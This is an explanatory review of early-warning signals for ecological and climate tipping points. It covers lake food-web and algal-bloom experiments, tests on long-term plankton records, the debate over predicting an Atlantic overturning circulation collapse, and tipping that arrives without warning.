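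The 13 months run from the warning to the end of the transition. Carpenter and colleagues say that the warnings appeared while the transition was under way. By July 2009 they had already added most of the bass, and the large new generation of young fish arrived that summer. The experiment therefore shows that the signals can reveal a transition in a food web well before it ends, but not that they appear before it begins. The results also do not identify the type of threshold, since Carpenter and colleagues did not know the exact mechanism.

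Paul Lake served as the reference. The two lakes have the same weather and similar surroundings, so a heatwave or storm that increased the variance in both would not count as a warning. Water flows from Paul Lake into Peter Lake, so nothing the researchers add to Peter Lake can reach the reference. The comparison also needs a baseline, because neighbouring lakes can differ even without an experiment. In each of the three years before the experiment, chlorophyll had varied less in Peter Lake, relative to its average, than in Paul Lake. The higher variability in Peter Lake in 2009 reversed this pattern.

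Comparison with a reference lake makes up for some of the imprecision of short windows. An autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from 28 daily readings has a standard error of about 0.17, so many apparent changes in a single lake would be noise. Carpenter and colleagues also tested whether the chlorophyll records contained patterns that standard linear models could not explain. They found such patterns in Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not in Paul Lake (p = 0.184). The experiment compared only one altered lake with one unaltered lake, so it could not rule out a chance event that affected only Peter Lake.

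The researchers describe the conditions as ideal because they drove the change slowly, took measurements often and knew where to look. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter cautions that an early-warning system requires intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

### Stopping an algal bloom

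A second trial, led by Michael Pace and described in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017), tested whether people could act on a warning, which the bass experiment had not done. The researchers gradually added nutrients to an experimental lake and planned to stop once the indicators exceeded limits set in advance. Of the two reference lakes, one was enriched throughout and the other received no added nutrients.

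In 2015, Peter Lake was again the experimental lake and Paul Lake the reference without nutrients. The team added phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter Lake every day from 1 June, at a rate of 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, and stopped on 29 June because the indicators had given a warning (Batt, Eason and Garmestani 2019, *Time scale of resilience loss*). According to the University of Virginia, the algae then declined quickly and Peter Lake became similar to Paul Lake, while a large bloom formed in a third lake that continued to receive nutrients. Pace said the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

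This is stronger evidence than a signal found in old data, because the researchers set the rule beforehand and acted on it as the measurements came in. Of the two reference lakes, Paul Lake showed how the indicators behave in an ordinary summer, and the continuously enriched lake was used to estimate what would have happened in Peter Lake without the intervention. That estimate is imperfect because it relies on a single, different lake. Peter Lake's bloom might have been smaller than that lake's even if the team had kept adding nutrients.

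The intervention was also unusually easy because the team controlled the extra nutrients and could cut them off in a day, whereas a lake manager may have to persuade hundreds of farmers to use less fertiliser. The difficulty of reversing a change also depends on the type of threshold. Batt and colleagues compare the bloom to models with a Hopf bifurcation, in which algae and zooplankton begin to oscillate as nutrients increase. They also simulate the release of phosphorus from lake sediment, which involves a fold. In that model, the clear-water state disappears when phosphorus input reaches about 1.0 gram per square metre per year. A manager who acted after the lake had turned murky would have to cut the input almost in half, to below about 0.52, to make it clear again.

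Hastings and colleagues note that ecosystems can change slowly near a tipping point, so quick action may still rescue one that has in effect already passed it.

Other enrichment experiments gave more mixed results. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, report six whole-lake nutrient additions. Blooms followed in five, and at least one indicator gave a warning before the peak in all but one. This standard is generous because a warning from any one of several indicators counted. Pace (2017), in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*, reports more alarms before large blooms than before weak ones. For a manager, these failures are more tolerable because the missed blooms tend to be the less harmful ones.

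Researchers have also tested whether maps of a lake can replace long records. As a lake loses stability, algae levels should vary more across it, while neighbouring places should become more alike. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found these changes before a bloom in an enriched lake but not in the unenriched reference lake. Buelo, Pace and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, compared measures over time with spatial measures during another bloom. The standard deviation over time rose before the bloom and triggered alarms for several variables. The spatial measures varied so much between surveys that they often showed no difference between the enriched lake and the reference lake.

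### Nine lakes without an experimenter

Few lakes have a nearby reference lake or a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on long-term plankton records from nine lakes in Japan, Israel, Europe and the United States. Technicians had sampled the lakes weekly, fortnightly or monthly for general monitoring.

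O'Brien and colleagues first determined which lakes had crossed a threshold. They assessed the plant-like plankton and animal plankton in each lake separately, which gave 18 cases. To count as a critical transition, a case needed an abrupt break over time, a matching break when plankton was plotted against environmental conditions, and two distinct clusters of values. Only four of the 18 qualified, though several others had changed abruptly without meeting all three conditions.

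They then cut off the records before the transitions, calculated 21 indicators and checked whether each one gave a warning. The table shows estimated rates for three approaches. EWSNet is a neural network trained on simulated transitions, and O'Brien and colleagues ran it on both the original plankton values and values rescaled to a fixed range. The maximum autocorrelation factor combines several plankton records into the mixture with the strongest autocorrelation.

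| Indicator | Data | Warning before a critical transition | False alarm when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, original values | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, original values | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, rescaled values | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, rescaled values | Yearly | 8% | 3% |
| Maximum autocorrelation factor | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Maximum autocorrelation factor | Yearly | 70% | 48% |

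An indicator is informative only if it gives a warning more often before transitions than at other times. With the original values, EWSNet caught nearly every transition because it gave a warning for almost every record. The data included 44 individual plankton records from before critical transitions and 242 others. At the monthly rates in the table, EWSNet would correctly flag about 40 of the 44 and wrongly flag about 194 of the 242. Only 17% of its warnings would be right, compared with the 15% of all records that came from before a transition. The maximum autocorrelation factor had the best balance across monthly and yearly data, but it still gave a false alarm about half the time.

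Simpler indicators did not do much better. Among rolling-window indicators for single records, lag-1 autocorrelation was the most reliable when the record did precede a transition. But overall, these indicators classified only 29% of cases correctly in yearly data. Indicators that used windows growing from a fixed starting point classified 67% correctly for single records and 71% for combined records. The uncertainty ranges for all three figures included 50%, the score expected from guessing.

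These results may even overstate how well the signals work. There are many ways to remove trends and seasons from a record, and O'Brien and colleagues chose the combination that gave the most correct predictions for the lakes with transitions, in order to give the signals their best chance. A manager who did not yet know the outcome could not do this, and the choice raised the probability of a correct prediction by 0.08 to 0.24.

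O'Brien and colleagues say their findings of poor performance broadly agree with two 2016 assessments of long-term aquatic records, one of which Burthe led. Both assessments tested only the traditional rolling-window indicators on single records.

### Why results get worse outside experiments

The driver is harder to identify in a monitored lake than in a laboratory experiment. Dai and colleagues chose the dilution factor and held it constant, while O'Brien and colleagues had to combine water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus into a single measure of environmental conditions. That measure would not include other changes that might push the lake towards its threshold, such as a new species or a change in fishing. If the driver jumps suddenly, the lake can also change abruptly without slowing down first.

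Sampling is often too sparse to detect slowing in fast-growing organisms. If plankton's recovery slowed as much as the yeast's did, the lag-1 autocorrelation in monthly samples would rise only from almost zero to 0.01, which is too small a change to detect. Monthly data can still reveal slowing in something that recovers over many months, such as phosphorus in sediment. Batt and colleagues found similar changes in autocorrelation across the time scales they tested in Peter Lake, but they started with readings every five minutes.

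Yearly averages provide very few values for estimating autocorrelation. After O'Brien and colleagues removed the data from the transition onwards, their records had a median length of 17 years, so a window covering half the record contained about eight values. With so few values, the standard error of an autocorrelation of 0.5 would be nearly 0.4. Dai and colleagues could pool at least 230 readings at each dilution factor because they had 46 copies of the same population. A lake has no such copies, and a neighbouring lake is useful as a reference only if it responds to the weather in much the same way and is not itself approaching a threshold.

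Researchers do not always agree on whether or when a transition happened. Earlier studies had identified abrupt shifts in four of the nine lakes, including Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. O'Brien and colleagues did not class the Mendota shift as a critical transition, but they did find one in neighbouring Lake Monona, where the earlier literature had reported no shift. They call their classifications a "best guess". If the chosen date is too late, the score can be too high, because the record includes part of the transition and the resulting jump in variance looks like a successful prediction. A date that is too early can lower the score by leaving out the years with the clearest signal.

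The choice of organisms to measure also matters. In Peter Lake, earlier experiments and a model had suggested that chlorophyll would respond strongly. O'Brien and colleagues tested every type of plankton with a usable record, including many that might never show slowing, because most managers lack a model that would tell them which to watch. This makes their test stricter than the lake experiments, but closer to applying the signals to an unfamiliar lake. O'Brien and colleagues suggest fitting methods to each lake, or tracking its general stability without assuming that a critical transition is coming.

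Reviews from 2026 are similarly cautious about using the signals in practice. Hastings and colleagues write that many proposed methods need longer and better records than ecologists have. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that, despite supportive experiments, the signals are not yet an operational forecasting tool. They recommend using the signals alongside other monitoring, as estimates of how resilience is changing rather than as firm predictions of collapse.

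## The Atlantic overturning circulation as a test of climate warnings

A lake manager can use an estimate of the lake's resilience without knowing when it might collapse. Climate researchers have also tried to predict when the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) might collapse, and two of them have published a date. Unlike the experimental lakes, the Atlantic has no neighbour to compare it with.

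The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Surface water sinks in the far north because cold, salty water is dense. The circulation supplies much of the salt, so if it weakens, the northern water becomes less dense, less of it sinks, and the circulation weakens further. In a simple model from 1961, Stommel showed that the AMOC could have two stable states, one strong and one weak. Some modern climate models also have a second state, but many do not. Moored instruments, submarine cables and satellites have monitored the flow continuously only since 2004. For earlier periods, researchers infer it from temperature or salinity.

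The flow can weaken without becoming less stable. If warming lowered its resting strength by a third but left its recovery rate unchanged, it would still recover from a disturbance as quickly as before. Stability can also fall much faster than the flow's strength, just as the harvested population's recovery rate fell much faster than its density.

### Slowing down in indirect records

*Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2021) examines eight indirect indices of the AMOC for critical slowing down. Four use sea-surface temperatures from 1870, and four use salinity from 1900. The most widely used index is the average temperature of the subpolar gyre, a system of rotating currents south of Greenland, minus the global average. Part of this region has cooled while most of the world has warmed, as expected if the AMOC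 were delivering less heat.

Boers guarded against changes in the noise by estimating the recovery rate from how much each index changed between readings, using a method that lets the memory of the noise vary over time. A rate of 1 means a disturbance has disappeared by the next reading, and 0 means it never fades. The rate fell almost linearly over the last century, from close to 1 to close to 0. Variance and autocorrelation also rose significantly in almost every index. Boers concluded that the AMOC might have lost nearly all its stability.

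Boers then repeated the analysis on 15 climate models. The recovery rate of the flow fell significantly in six models and that of the temperature index in three, but no model showed both declines. Boers took this as a reason to doubt the models, which probably make the AMOC too stable because they misrepresent how fresh water leaves the North Atlantic. The lack of overlap could equally be a reason to doubt the index.

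A climate model provides some evidence that the AMOC would show critical slowing down before a collapse. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) added fresh water to the model's North Atlantic until the circulation collapsed. Autocorrelation and variance gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, whereas the temperature records Boers used cover about 150 years.

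Those records also have gaps, especially in the early decades, when few ships took measurements. In *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (2023), Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues, including Boers, tested whether the gaps, or the methods used to fill them, could have created Boers's result. They generated thousands of versions of the temperature index that were consistent with the known measurement errors, and compared each with surrogate records. This test was stricter than Boers's original one, which had overestimated significance.

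The decline in the recovery rate was significant at the 5% level in 86% of versions of a dataset that leaves the gaps empty, and in 65% of versions of one that fills most of them. Variance did not rise overall. It fell until the 1950s, probably because the averages came to include more measurements and so fluctuated less.

### A date for the collapse

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, 2023) used monthly temperatures in the subpolar gyre from 1870 to 2020. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the global average, because the gyre warms faster than the world as a whole. They chose the factor of two by comparing the result with more direct estimates of the flow between 1957 and 2004.

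They assumed that the AMOC is approaching a fold:

dx/dt = μ − A(x − m)² + noise

where x is the temperature index, A sets the time scale and m is the value of x at which the stable and unstable states meet. The control parameter μ is constant until some starting year, then falls in a straight line to zero, where the circulation collapses. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did not have to specify what μ is physically, only that it changes steadily.

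In this equation the recovery rate is λ = 2√(Aμ), so its square should also fall in a straight line. Their first estimate applies the extrapolation for folds described earlier:

1. In a sliding window, they subtracted a linear trend and measured the variance V and the autocorrelation.
2. From these they calculated the recovery rate and the noise strength σ, and then Aμ = (σ²/4V)², which is a quarter of λ².
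3. They tried starting years from 1910 to 1950 and windows of 45 to 65 years. A start in 1924 and a 55-year window gave the best fit.
4. They extended the fitted line to zero. It began at 2.34 per year squared and took 133 years to get there, which puts the collapse in 2057.

Their second estimate used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. This method does not use windows, and it gave a date of 2065. To find the uncertainty, they simulated the fitted equation 1,000 times and estimated the date again from each simulation. The middle 95% of these dates ran from 2037 to 2109. They also repeated the calculation with different corrections for global warming.

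| Method | Multiple of the global average subtracted | Estimated year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 2057 | – |
| Maximum likelihood | 2 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

The intervals show how much the date would vary if the fitted equation were correct. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are involved. They add that noise could tip the circulation before μ reaches zero, and that a collapse might be only partial.

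The date depends heavily on assuming a fold. According to the straight-line fit, the recovery rate fell from 3.1 per year in 1924 to 2.1 in the early 1990s, the middle of the last window. The remaining two-thirds of the decline to zero is extrapolation. If the recovery rate itself fell in a straight line through the same two values, as it would near a Hopf bifurcation, it would reach zero around 2150.

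Small errors in the early data can also shift the predicted date by decades. With constant noise, a fall from 3.1 to 2.1 raises the variance by about 44%. If the true variance at the start was 10% higher than the measured value, the same extrapolation for a fold would give a date of about 2090 instead of 2057. If it was 20% higher, the date would be about 2150. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen preferred variance to autocorrelation because it reveals a change with a shorter window, about 50 years instead of 75 in their example. But gaps in the early records distort variance more than any other indicator.

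### Why the range of dates is too wide to use

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues argued in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024) that nobody can reliably calculate a tipping date from historical data. Boers, whose 2021 paper had reported warning signs in the Atlantic circulation, was a co-author.

They first tested the methods on 10,000 simulated records of a system that cannot tip. Its average drifted downwards and its noise became more persistent, but its recovery rate never changed. The maximum-likelihood method predicted a collapse date every time. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave a date in about three-quarters of runs, and extrapolating Boers's recovery rate gave one in about half. The last result is due to chance, because an estimated trend is as likely to slope down as up when the true trend is flat. Most of those trends would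 have failed an ordinary significance test, but the extrapolation method does not include one.

A good statistical fit does not rule out this kind of error. The researchers also simulated a simplified AMOC that does have a fold but follows a slightly different equation. The maximum-likelihood dates were consistently too early, even though the fitted equation appeared to match the simulated data about as well as it had matched the real record.

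The assumption of steady change is also doubtful. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown roughly linearly since 1850, but it would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario with rapidly growing use of fossil fuels. Aerosol pollution has probably offset some of the circulation's weakening in recent decades, so the past change may not have been steady either. The threshold might even depend on the speed of warming, according to a *Nature Climate Change* paper quoted in *For Atlantic Circulation, a Faster Path to Slower Warming is Critical* (Sinclair, 2026).

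A method that does not allow for the AMOC's slow natural variation can also mistake it for the approach to a threshold. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's fitted equation, a disturbance fades to about a third of its size in four months, whereas in climate models the AMOC varies most over periods of five to 100 years. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the standard statistical signals before a simulated collapse depended on which stretch of the record they analysed. They propose tracking the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. Like the flutter margin, this indicator comes from a physical account of the instability, so its usefulness depends on whether the model has the right mechanism.

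The choice of data had the largest effect on the estimated collapse date. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood method to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's index, calculated from different temperature datasets. The estimates ranged from the 2000s to the 3000s. With other indices included, the latest estimate was after the year 4700. They then tried 200 versions of a single dataset that reflect its known uncertainties. The estimates spread over thousands of years, and for some indices almost a quarter of the versions gave no collapse.

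Only the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used showed variance rising throughout the record. Its gap-filling method reduces fluctuations where measurements are scarce, as they are early in the record, so at least part of the rise is artificial.

Ben-Yami and colleagues still defend looking for critical slowing down. The recovery rate and autocorrelation are less sensitive to these problems than an estimated tipping date is, and using them to detect a loss of stability does not require a forecast of future conditions.

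### What 27 climate models add

If the AMOC is not losing stability, something else must explain the critical slowing down in the temperature index. In *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations*, which appeared in October 2026 in the journal *PLOS Climate*, Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues looked for such an explanation in simulations of 1850 to 2014 from 27 climate models. The models come from the sixth Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which research centres run their models under common conditions.

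For each run, the researchers calculated the recovery rate, autocorrelation and variance of three records: the strength of the flow at 26.5°N, its strength at 35°N, and the sea-surface temperature index (Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues, 2024 preprint). Many models had several runs with different natural fluctuations, which made 133 runs and 399 records in total. The researchers compared each trend with trends in 1,000 random surrogates.

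At the 5% level, about seven of the 133 runs should show a significant trend in any one indicator of the temperature index by chance. The actual numbers were no higher than chance would produce, and no run showed the significant change in all three indicators that the researchers had found in observations. They therefore report no slowing down in the temperature index in any model.

The results for the flow were less uniform. Across all 399 records, the recovery rate fell significantly in 36, compared with about 20 expected by chance, and the excess came from the flow records. A few models had more significant results than chance would easily explain, but some of their runs had none. The researchers conclude that the AMOC in these models is generally not losing stability, and that studies should use many runs of each model because a single run can be misleading.

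The simulations include weather, greenhouse gases and aerosols, but none of these produced slowing down in the temperature index. The researchers' third conclusion is that if no process outside the AMOC can cause the signal in the models, the signal in real ocean observations probably reflects a change in the AMOC, possibly a loss of stability.

This inference assumes that at least some of the models represent well any other process that could slow the index down, as the researchers state on a 2026 conference poster about the study. If clouds, winds or pollution caused the observed slowing and the models simulate them badly, the signal would appear in the observations but not in the models. The same would happen if the AMOC were losing stability and the models made it too stable. The comparison alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

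The choice between them depends on which errors the models are more likely to contain. The models' known problems with fresh water in the Atlantic favour the researchers' explanation, because they are a specific reason why a model's AMOC would be too stable. But many models also get the temperature index wrong. The observed index has fallen by about 0.5°C per century, whereas in these models the AMOC strengthened between 1850 and 1985 and the index rose. The preprint attributes this partly to the models exaggerating the effect of aerosols. If the models misjudge how aerosols affect the region's average temperature, they might also misjudge how aerosols affect its fluctuations.

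The study also lacks a positive control, a case in which the circulation is known to be approaching collapse. The AMOC does not collapse before 2100 in any of the models, so the study can test the index for false alarms but cannot show that the index would slow down before a real collapse. In the preprint, Ben-Yami and colleagues said they could neither confirm nor deny that slowing down would reveal an approaching collapse. The published conclusion about the real AMOC is stronger, although it rests on the same kind of comparison.

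*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) partly addresses this gap by reporting critical slowing down in the eastern subpolar Atlantic in both observations and models. The signal agreed with a physical measure of AMOC stability based on fresh water. The models matched the observed signal only when warming exceeded the goal of the Paris Agreement. This supports the view that the models' AMOC is too stable, though the study still relies on the models to connect the signal to the circulation.

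Even if the signal is real, it might come from the subpolar gyre rather than the whole AMOC. The gyre may have its own tipping point, and the temperature index measures the gyre directly. The shells of long-lived bivalves provide a longer record of this region. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* (2025) uses them to identify two periods of declining stability, and the AMOC did not collapse after the first.

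### Whether the flow has weakened

Much of the public discussion concerns a separate question, the strength of the flow. Rahmstorf, Caesar and colleagues (2026) reviewed several kinds of evidence in *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* and concluded in November that the AMOC has been weakening in response to global warming. They accept that two decades of direct monitoring are too short to separate this trend from natural variation. In an October 2026 post, Rahmstorf pointed to two new preprints that used different methods and estimated the weakening over the last three decades at about 14% and 15%.

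*Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) states the opposite conclusion in its title. Much of the disagreement is about how far temperatures near Greenland reflect the AMOC. Changes in the atmosphere also affect these temperatures, and their relationship with the flow has varied over time.

A 15% decline in the AMOC would not show whether it is losing stability. The decline could be a gradual response that would stop if warming stopped, or part of the approach to a threshold. Claims about stability can also become more certain when they are repeated. Rahmstorf's post describes the *PLOS Climate* study as having found a loss of stability in the real AMOC, but the study's abstract says only that the observations "could indicate" one.

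### Two expert assessments

In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to discuss whether the AMOC can collapse, whether it has before and whether it will. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants broadly agreed that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application". Their main reasons were that the signals provide too little information without a deeper physical understanding of the system and that false positives are a serious concern.

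The participants also broadly agreed that human-caused warming will weaken the AMOC. They disagreed about whether it has weakened since about 1850, whether the cool region near Greenland is a reliable index of the flow, and whether the AMOC could tip under realistic conditions. The *PLOS Climate* study, published four months later, does not resolve these disagreements because it uses the disputed temperature index and relies on models to interpret that index.

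The workshop report also casts doubt on some of the evidence that had seemed to justify the method. Experiments such as Boulton and colleagues' caused a collapse by adding fresh water, sometimes in unrealistic amounts or places. Under global warming, a warmer atmosphere may matter more than added fresh water, because the ocean can release less heat to it. The circulation might then approach a threshold in a different way, or have no threshold at all. The participants also considered the evidence for total AMOC collapses in the distant past weaker than researchers once thought.

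It is unclear what a collapse would involve. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the collapses in climate simulations are true jumps between two stable states or temporary responses to changing conditions. In *The Ocean Circulation That Persists Even After a Key AMOC Component Fails*, Scharping (2026) describes research suggesting that overturning between the hemispheres could continue for centuries after deep water stops forming in the North Atlantic. An equation with one strong state and one collapsed state would not represent this outcome.

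Boers and colleagues had assessed the signals more favourably in an October 2025 review in *Nature Geoscience*. The review covered the AMOC, the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the South American monsoon. According to the Planetary Security Initiative's summary, *Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (2025), they concluded that observations suggest all four have become less stable in recent decades, and that unmitigated warming could push them past critical thresholds. They also called for a monitoring system.

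The review and the workshop disagree less than they seem to, because the review's main conclusion is only that stability has declined. But the workshop's concern about false positives also applies to that conclusion.

Researchers apply similar methods to all four cases, so the cases are not four independent confirmations. Each record also has its own weaknesses. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that the evidence for central-western Greenland comes from melt rates in three ice cores, which may not represent the whole ice sheet. Satellite records of the Amazon combine several instruments, and a less noisy new instrument can raise autocorrelation without any change in the forest. The systems also affect one another. According to the review, slowing down in one can spread to another and produce a false signal there, and a sudden change in one can tip another with little warning.

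## Why a threshold can arrive without warning, and a warning without a threshold

Critical slowing down warns of one kind of abrupt change, in which a resting state gradually loses its stability. Rodal, Krumscheid and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models*, call this bifurcation-induced tipping and describe two alternatives. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push a system into another state. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too quickly for the system to keep up. Either can happen while small disturbances still die away quickly. Conversely, variance and autocorrelation can rise in a system that is not approaching a threshold.

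### Large random pushes

Between 60,000 and 11,700 years ago, Greenland went through 22 cycles of abrupt warming and later cooling, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. The warmings took about 63 years on average. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, asked whether a bifurcation had caused them. They first simulated a system with two stable states:

dx/dt = x − x³ + μ + noise

When the control parameter μ is zero, the stable states are at x = 1 and x = −1, with an unstable state at 0. In one simulation, Ditlevsen and Johnsen moved μ steadily towards the fold at which the occupied state disappears, and both variance and autocorrelation rose before the jump. In another, they held μ at zero and made the noise stronger, and neither indicator rose before the jump.

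The strength of the noise greatly affects how long the system stays put, but has no effect on its recovery rate. A standard approximation for the average wait before a jump is

T ≈ 2π/√(λk) × e^(2B/σ²)

where λ is the recovery rate, k is the rate at which small displacements grow at the unstable state, σ is the noise strength and B is the height of the barrier between the two states, if they are pictured as valleys. Here λ is 2, k is 1 and B is ¼. With σ = 0.1, the average wait is about 10²² time units. With σ = 0.25, it is about 13,000. In both cases a small disturbance halves in 0.35 time units, so even a perfect measurement of recovery could not tell the two systems apart.

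In the ice core, Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of the warmings. The times between events were also consistent with random timing. They concluded that noise had caused the jumps and that predicting similar ones "might be wishful thinking".

They also proposed treating variance and autocorrelation as a warning only when both rise. This rule screens out some false alarms, but it can also reject a real warning if the noise weakens as the system approaches the threshold, as it did in Morr and colleagues' simulation.

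Later studies of the same events reached different conclusions. Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, found weak warning signals when they analysed the events together. They favoured a bifurcation as the explanation. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) looked for signals in individual events by separating fast fluctuations from slow ones, but still described the warmings as partly noise-induced.

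Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, used volcanic eruptions as the disturbance instead of relying on background noise. Single eruptions differ too much to compare, but averages over many should be similar. Lohmann divided each cold period into three equal parts, which contained 185, 181 and 160 eruptions in total, and compared the average response in eight records from one ice core. The response was the same in all three parts, so there was no sign of slowing before the warmings. Before the abrupt coolings, three of the eight records showed a stronger response that lasted about two years longer.

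Variance had nevertheless risen in all eight records before the warmings. Part of this rise may come from the ice itself, because snowfall tended to increase during cold periods and thicker annual layers preserve more year-to-year variation. The eruption test is less affected by this problem and by changing noise, but it could miss slowing in a part of the climate that the eight records do not reflect.

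If a jump comes purely by chance, no measurement of recovery can predict when it will happen. An observer who knows the barrier and the noise strength can still estimate how likely a jump is in a given period, but the estimate is very sensitive to errors in those values. If the true noise strength in the example were 0.22 instead of 0.25, the average wait would be ten times as long.

### Two states that both stay stable

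Below 0°C, ice is more stable than liquid water, but very pure water can stay liquid well below that temperature until a crystal starts to form. Freezing is a first-order transition, which means that the favoured state changes at a definite temperature, but the old state remains stable to small disturbances on both sides of it.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen's equation behaves similarly. The upper state is favoured when μ is positive and the lower state when μ is negative, but the upper state does not disappear until μ falls to about −0.385. The table shows how the upper state changes around μ = 0, with a noise strength of 0.25.

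| μ | Recovery rate in the upper state | Average wait before a jump down | Share of time in the upper state over the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 390,000 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 13,000 | 50% |
| −0.1 | 1.68 | 760 | 0.2% |

The system's long-run behaviour reverses while its recovery rate falls by only about a quarter. An observer with a short record could easily miss a drop that small, and extrapolating the recovery rates in a straight line would put the threshold well beyond the point where the behaviour reverses.

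Evidence of the second state is more useful here than a trend in the recovery rate. Flickering can reveal that state if the system has already visited it briefly. Otherwise, the observer needs a physical model or an experiment that pushes the system hard enough to find the barrier, as Dai and colleagues did when they started yeast cultures at many different densities.

Slowing can also be absent in systems that never come to rest. A chaotic system moves irregularly within a limited region, called its attractor. In a crisis, the attractor collides with an unstable state or cycle and suddenly expands or disappears. Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, list crises among the bifurcations that critical slowing down does not precede. But in their noise-free simulations of four competing species, indicators performed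 well before most of the bifurcations they tested. The attractor's size and shape changed gradually beforehand, which altered the statistics of the motion. These warnings depend on the system, so an observer cannot assume that variance will rise.

### Conditions that change too fast

Rate-induced tipping can occur even if the recovery rate would be the same under every fixed set of conditions. Consider

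dx/dt = 1 − (x − m)²

which has a stable state at x = m + 1 and an unstable one at x = m − 1. For any fixed m, the recovery rate is 2. Now let m rise at a speed r. The system's position relative to m, y = x − m, follows

dy/dt = 1 − r − y²

At r = 0.75, the system keeps following the stable state but lags behind it, with y settling at 0.5 instead of 1. Above r = 1, it cannot keep up. At r = 2, the unstable state overtakes the system after about 1.6 time units, and the system then moves away from the stable state even if m stops rising.

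Recovery does slow somewhat in this example. While the system trails at a constant distance, small disturbances die away at a rate of 2√(1 − r), which falls from 2 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 0.75. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, studied a similar model with noise and found that variance and autocorrelation rose, but only some time after the stable state was moving fastest. Tipping was also delayed. The signals can therefore appear, but they may leave little or no time to act.

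The Atlantic overturning circulation may be vulnerable to this kind of tipping. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide in a climate model to about four times its pre-industrial level at three different rates. Atmospheric carbon dioxide is currently rising by about 2.6 parts per million (ppm) a year.

| Increase in carbon dioxide (ppm per year) | Length of simulation (years) | Outcome |
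|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,750 | Circulation stable up to 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 | 350 | Collapse begins at 2.02°C |
| 5.0 | 175 | Collapse begins at 1.99°C |

Under slow warming, surface water in the far north became lighter at about the same rate as the deeper water, so it could still sink. Under fast warming, the surface water became lighter first and stopped sinking. No single warming threshold fits these results, because the circulation survived at 5.5°C in one run and began to collapse near 2°C in the others.

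The exact temperatures are less certain. The researchers added a constant flow of fresh water to the North Atlantic to correct for a bias that makes the model's circulation too stable. With a smaller flow, the circulation recovered under a moderate emissions scenario in which it had collapsed with the larger flow. They avoid calling the collapse a tipping point because the circulation might eventually recover.

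Rapid change also makes ordinary bifurcations harder to detect. In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) simulated a system approaching a fold and varied the ratio of its response time to the time over which conditions changed. With the best choice of sliding window, variance and autocorrelation were useful only when this ratio was below about 0.1, and a poor choice could lower that limit to below 0.01. They roughly estimate that the ratio is much higher than these limits for parts of the climate, assuming that conditions change over 50 years.

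| System | Response time (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1,000–15,000 | 20–300 |
| Amazon rainforest | 50–200 | 1–4 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 15–300 | 0.3–6 |

Measurements across space can help because they do not require a long window. In the simulations, spatial variance and autocorrelation were still of some use at a ratio of about 1 if different places fluctuated more or less independently. They were useless when fluctuations extended across the whole system. Clarke and colleagues expect spatial signals to suit forests better than ocean currents, and suggest that systems that are both tightly connected and changing quickly may need different methods. Their model had only one spatial dimension and simple noise, so these limits are approximate.

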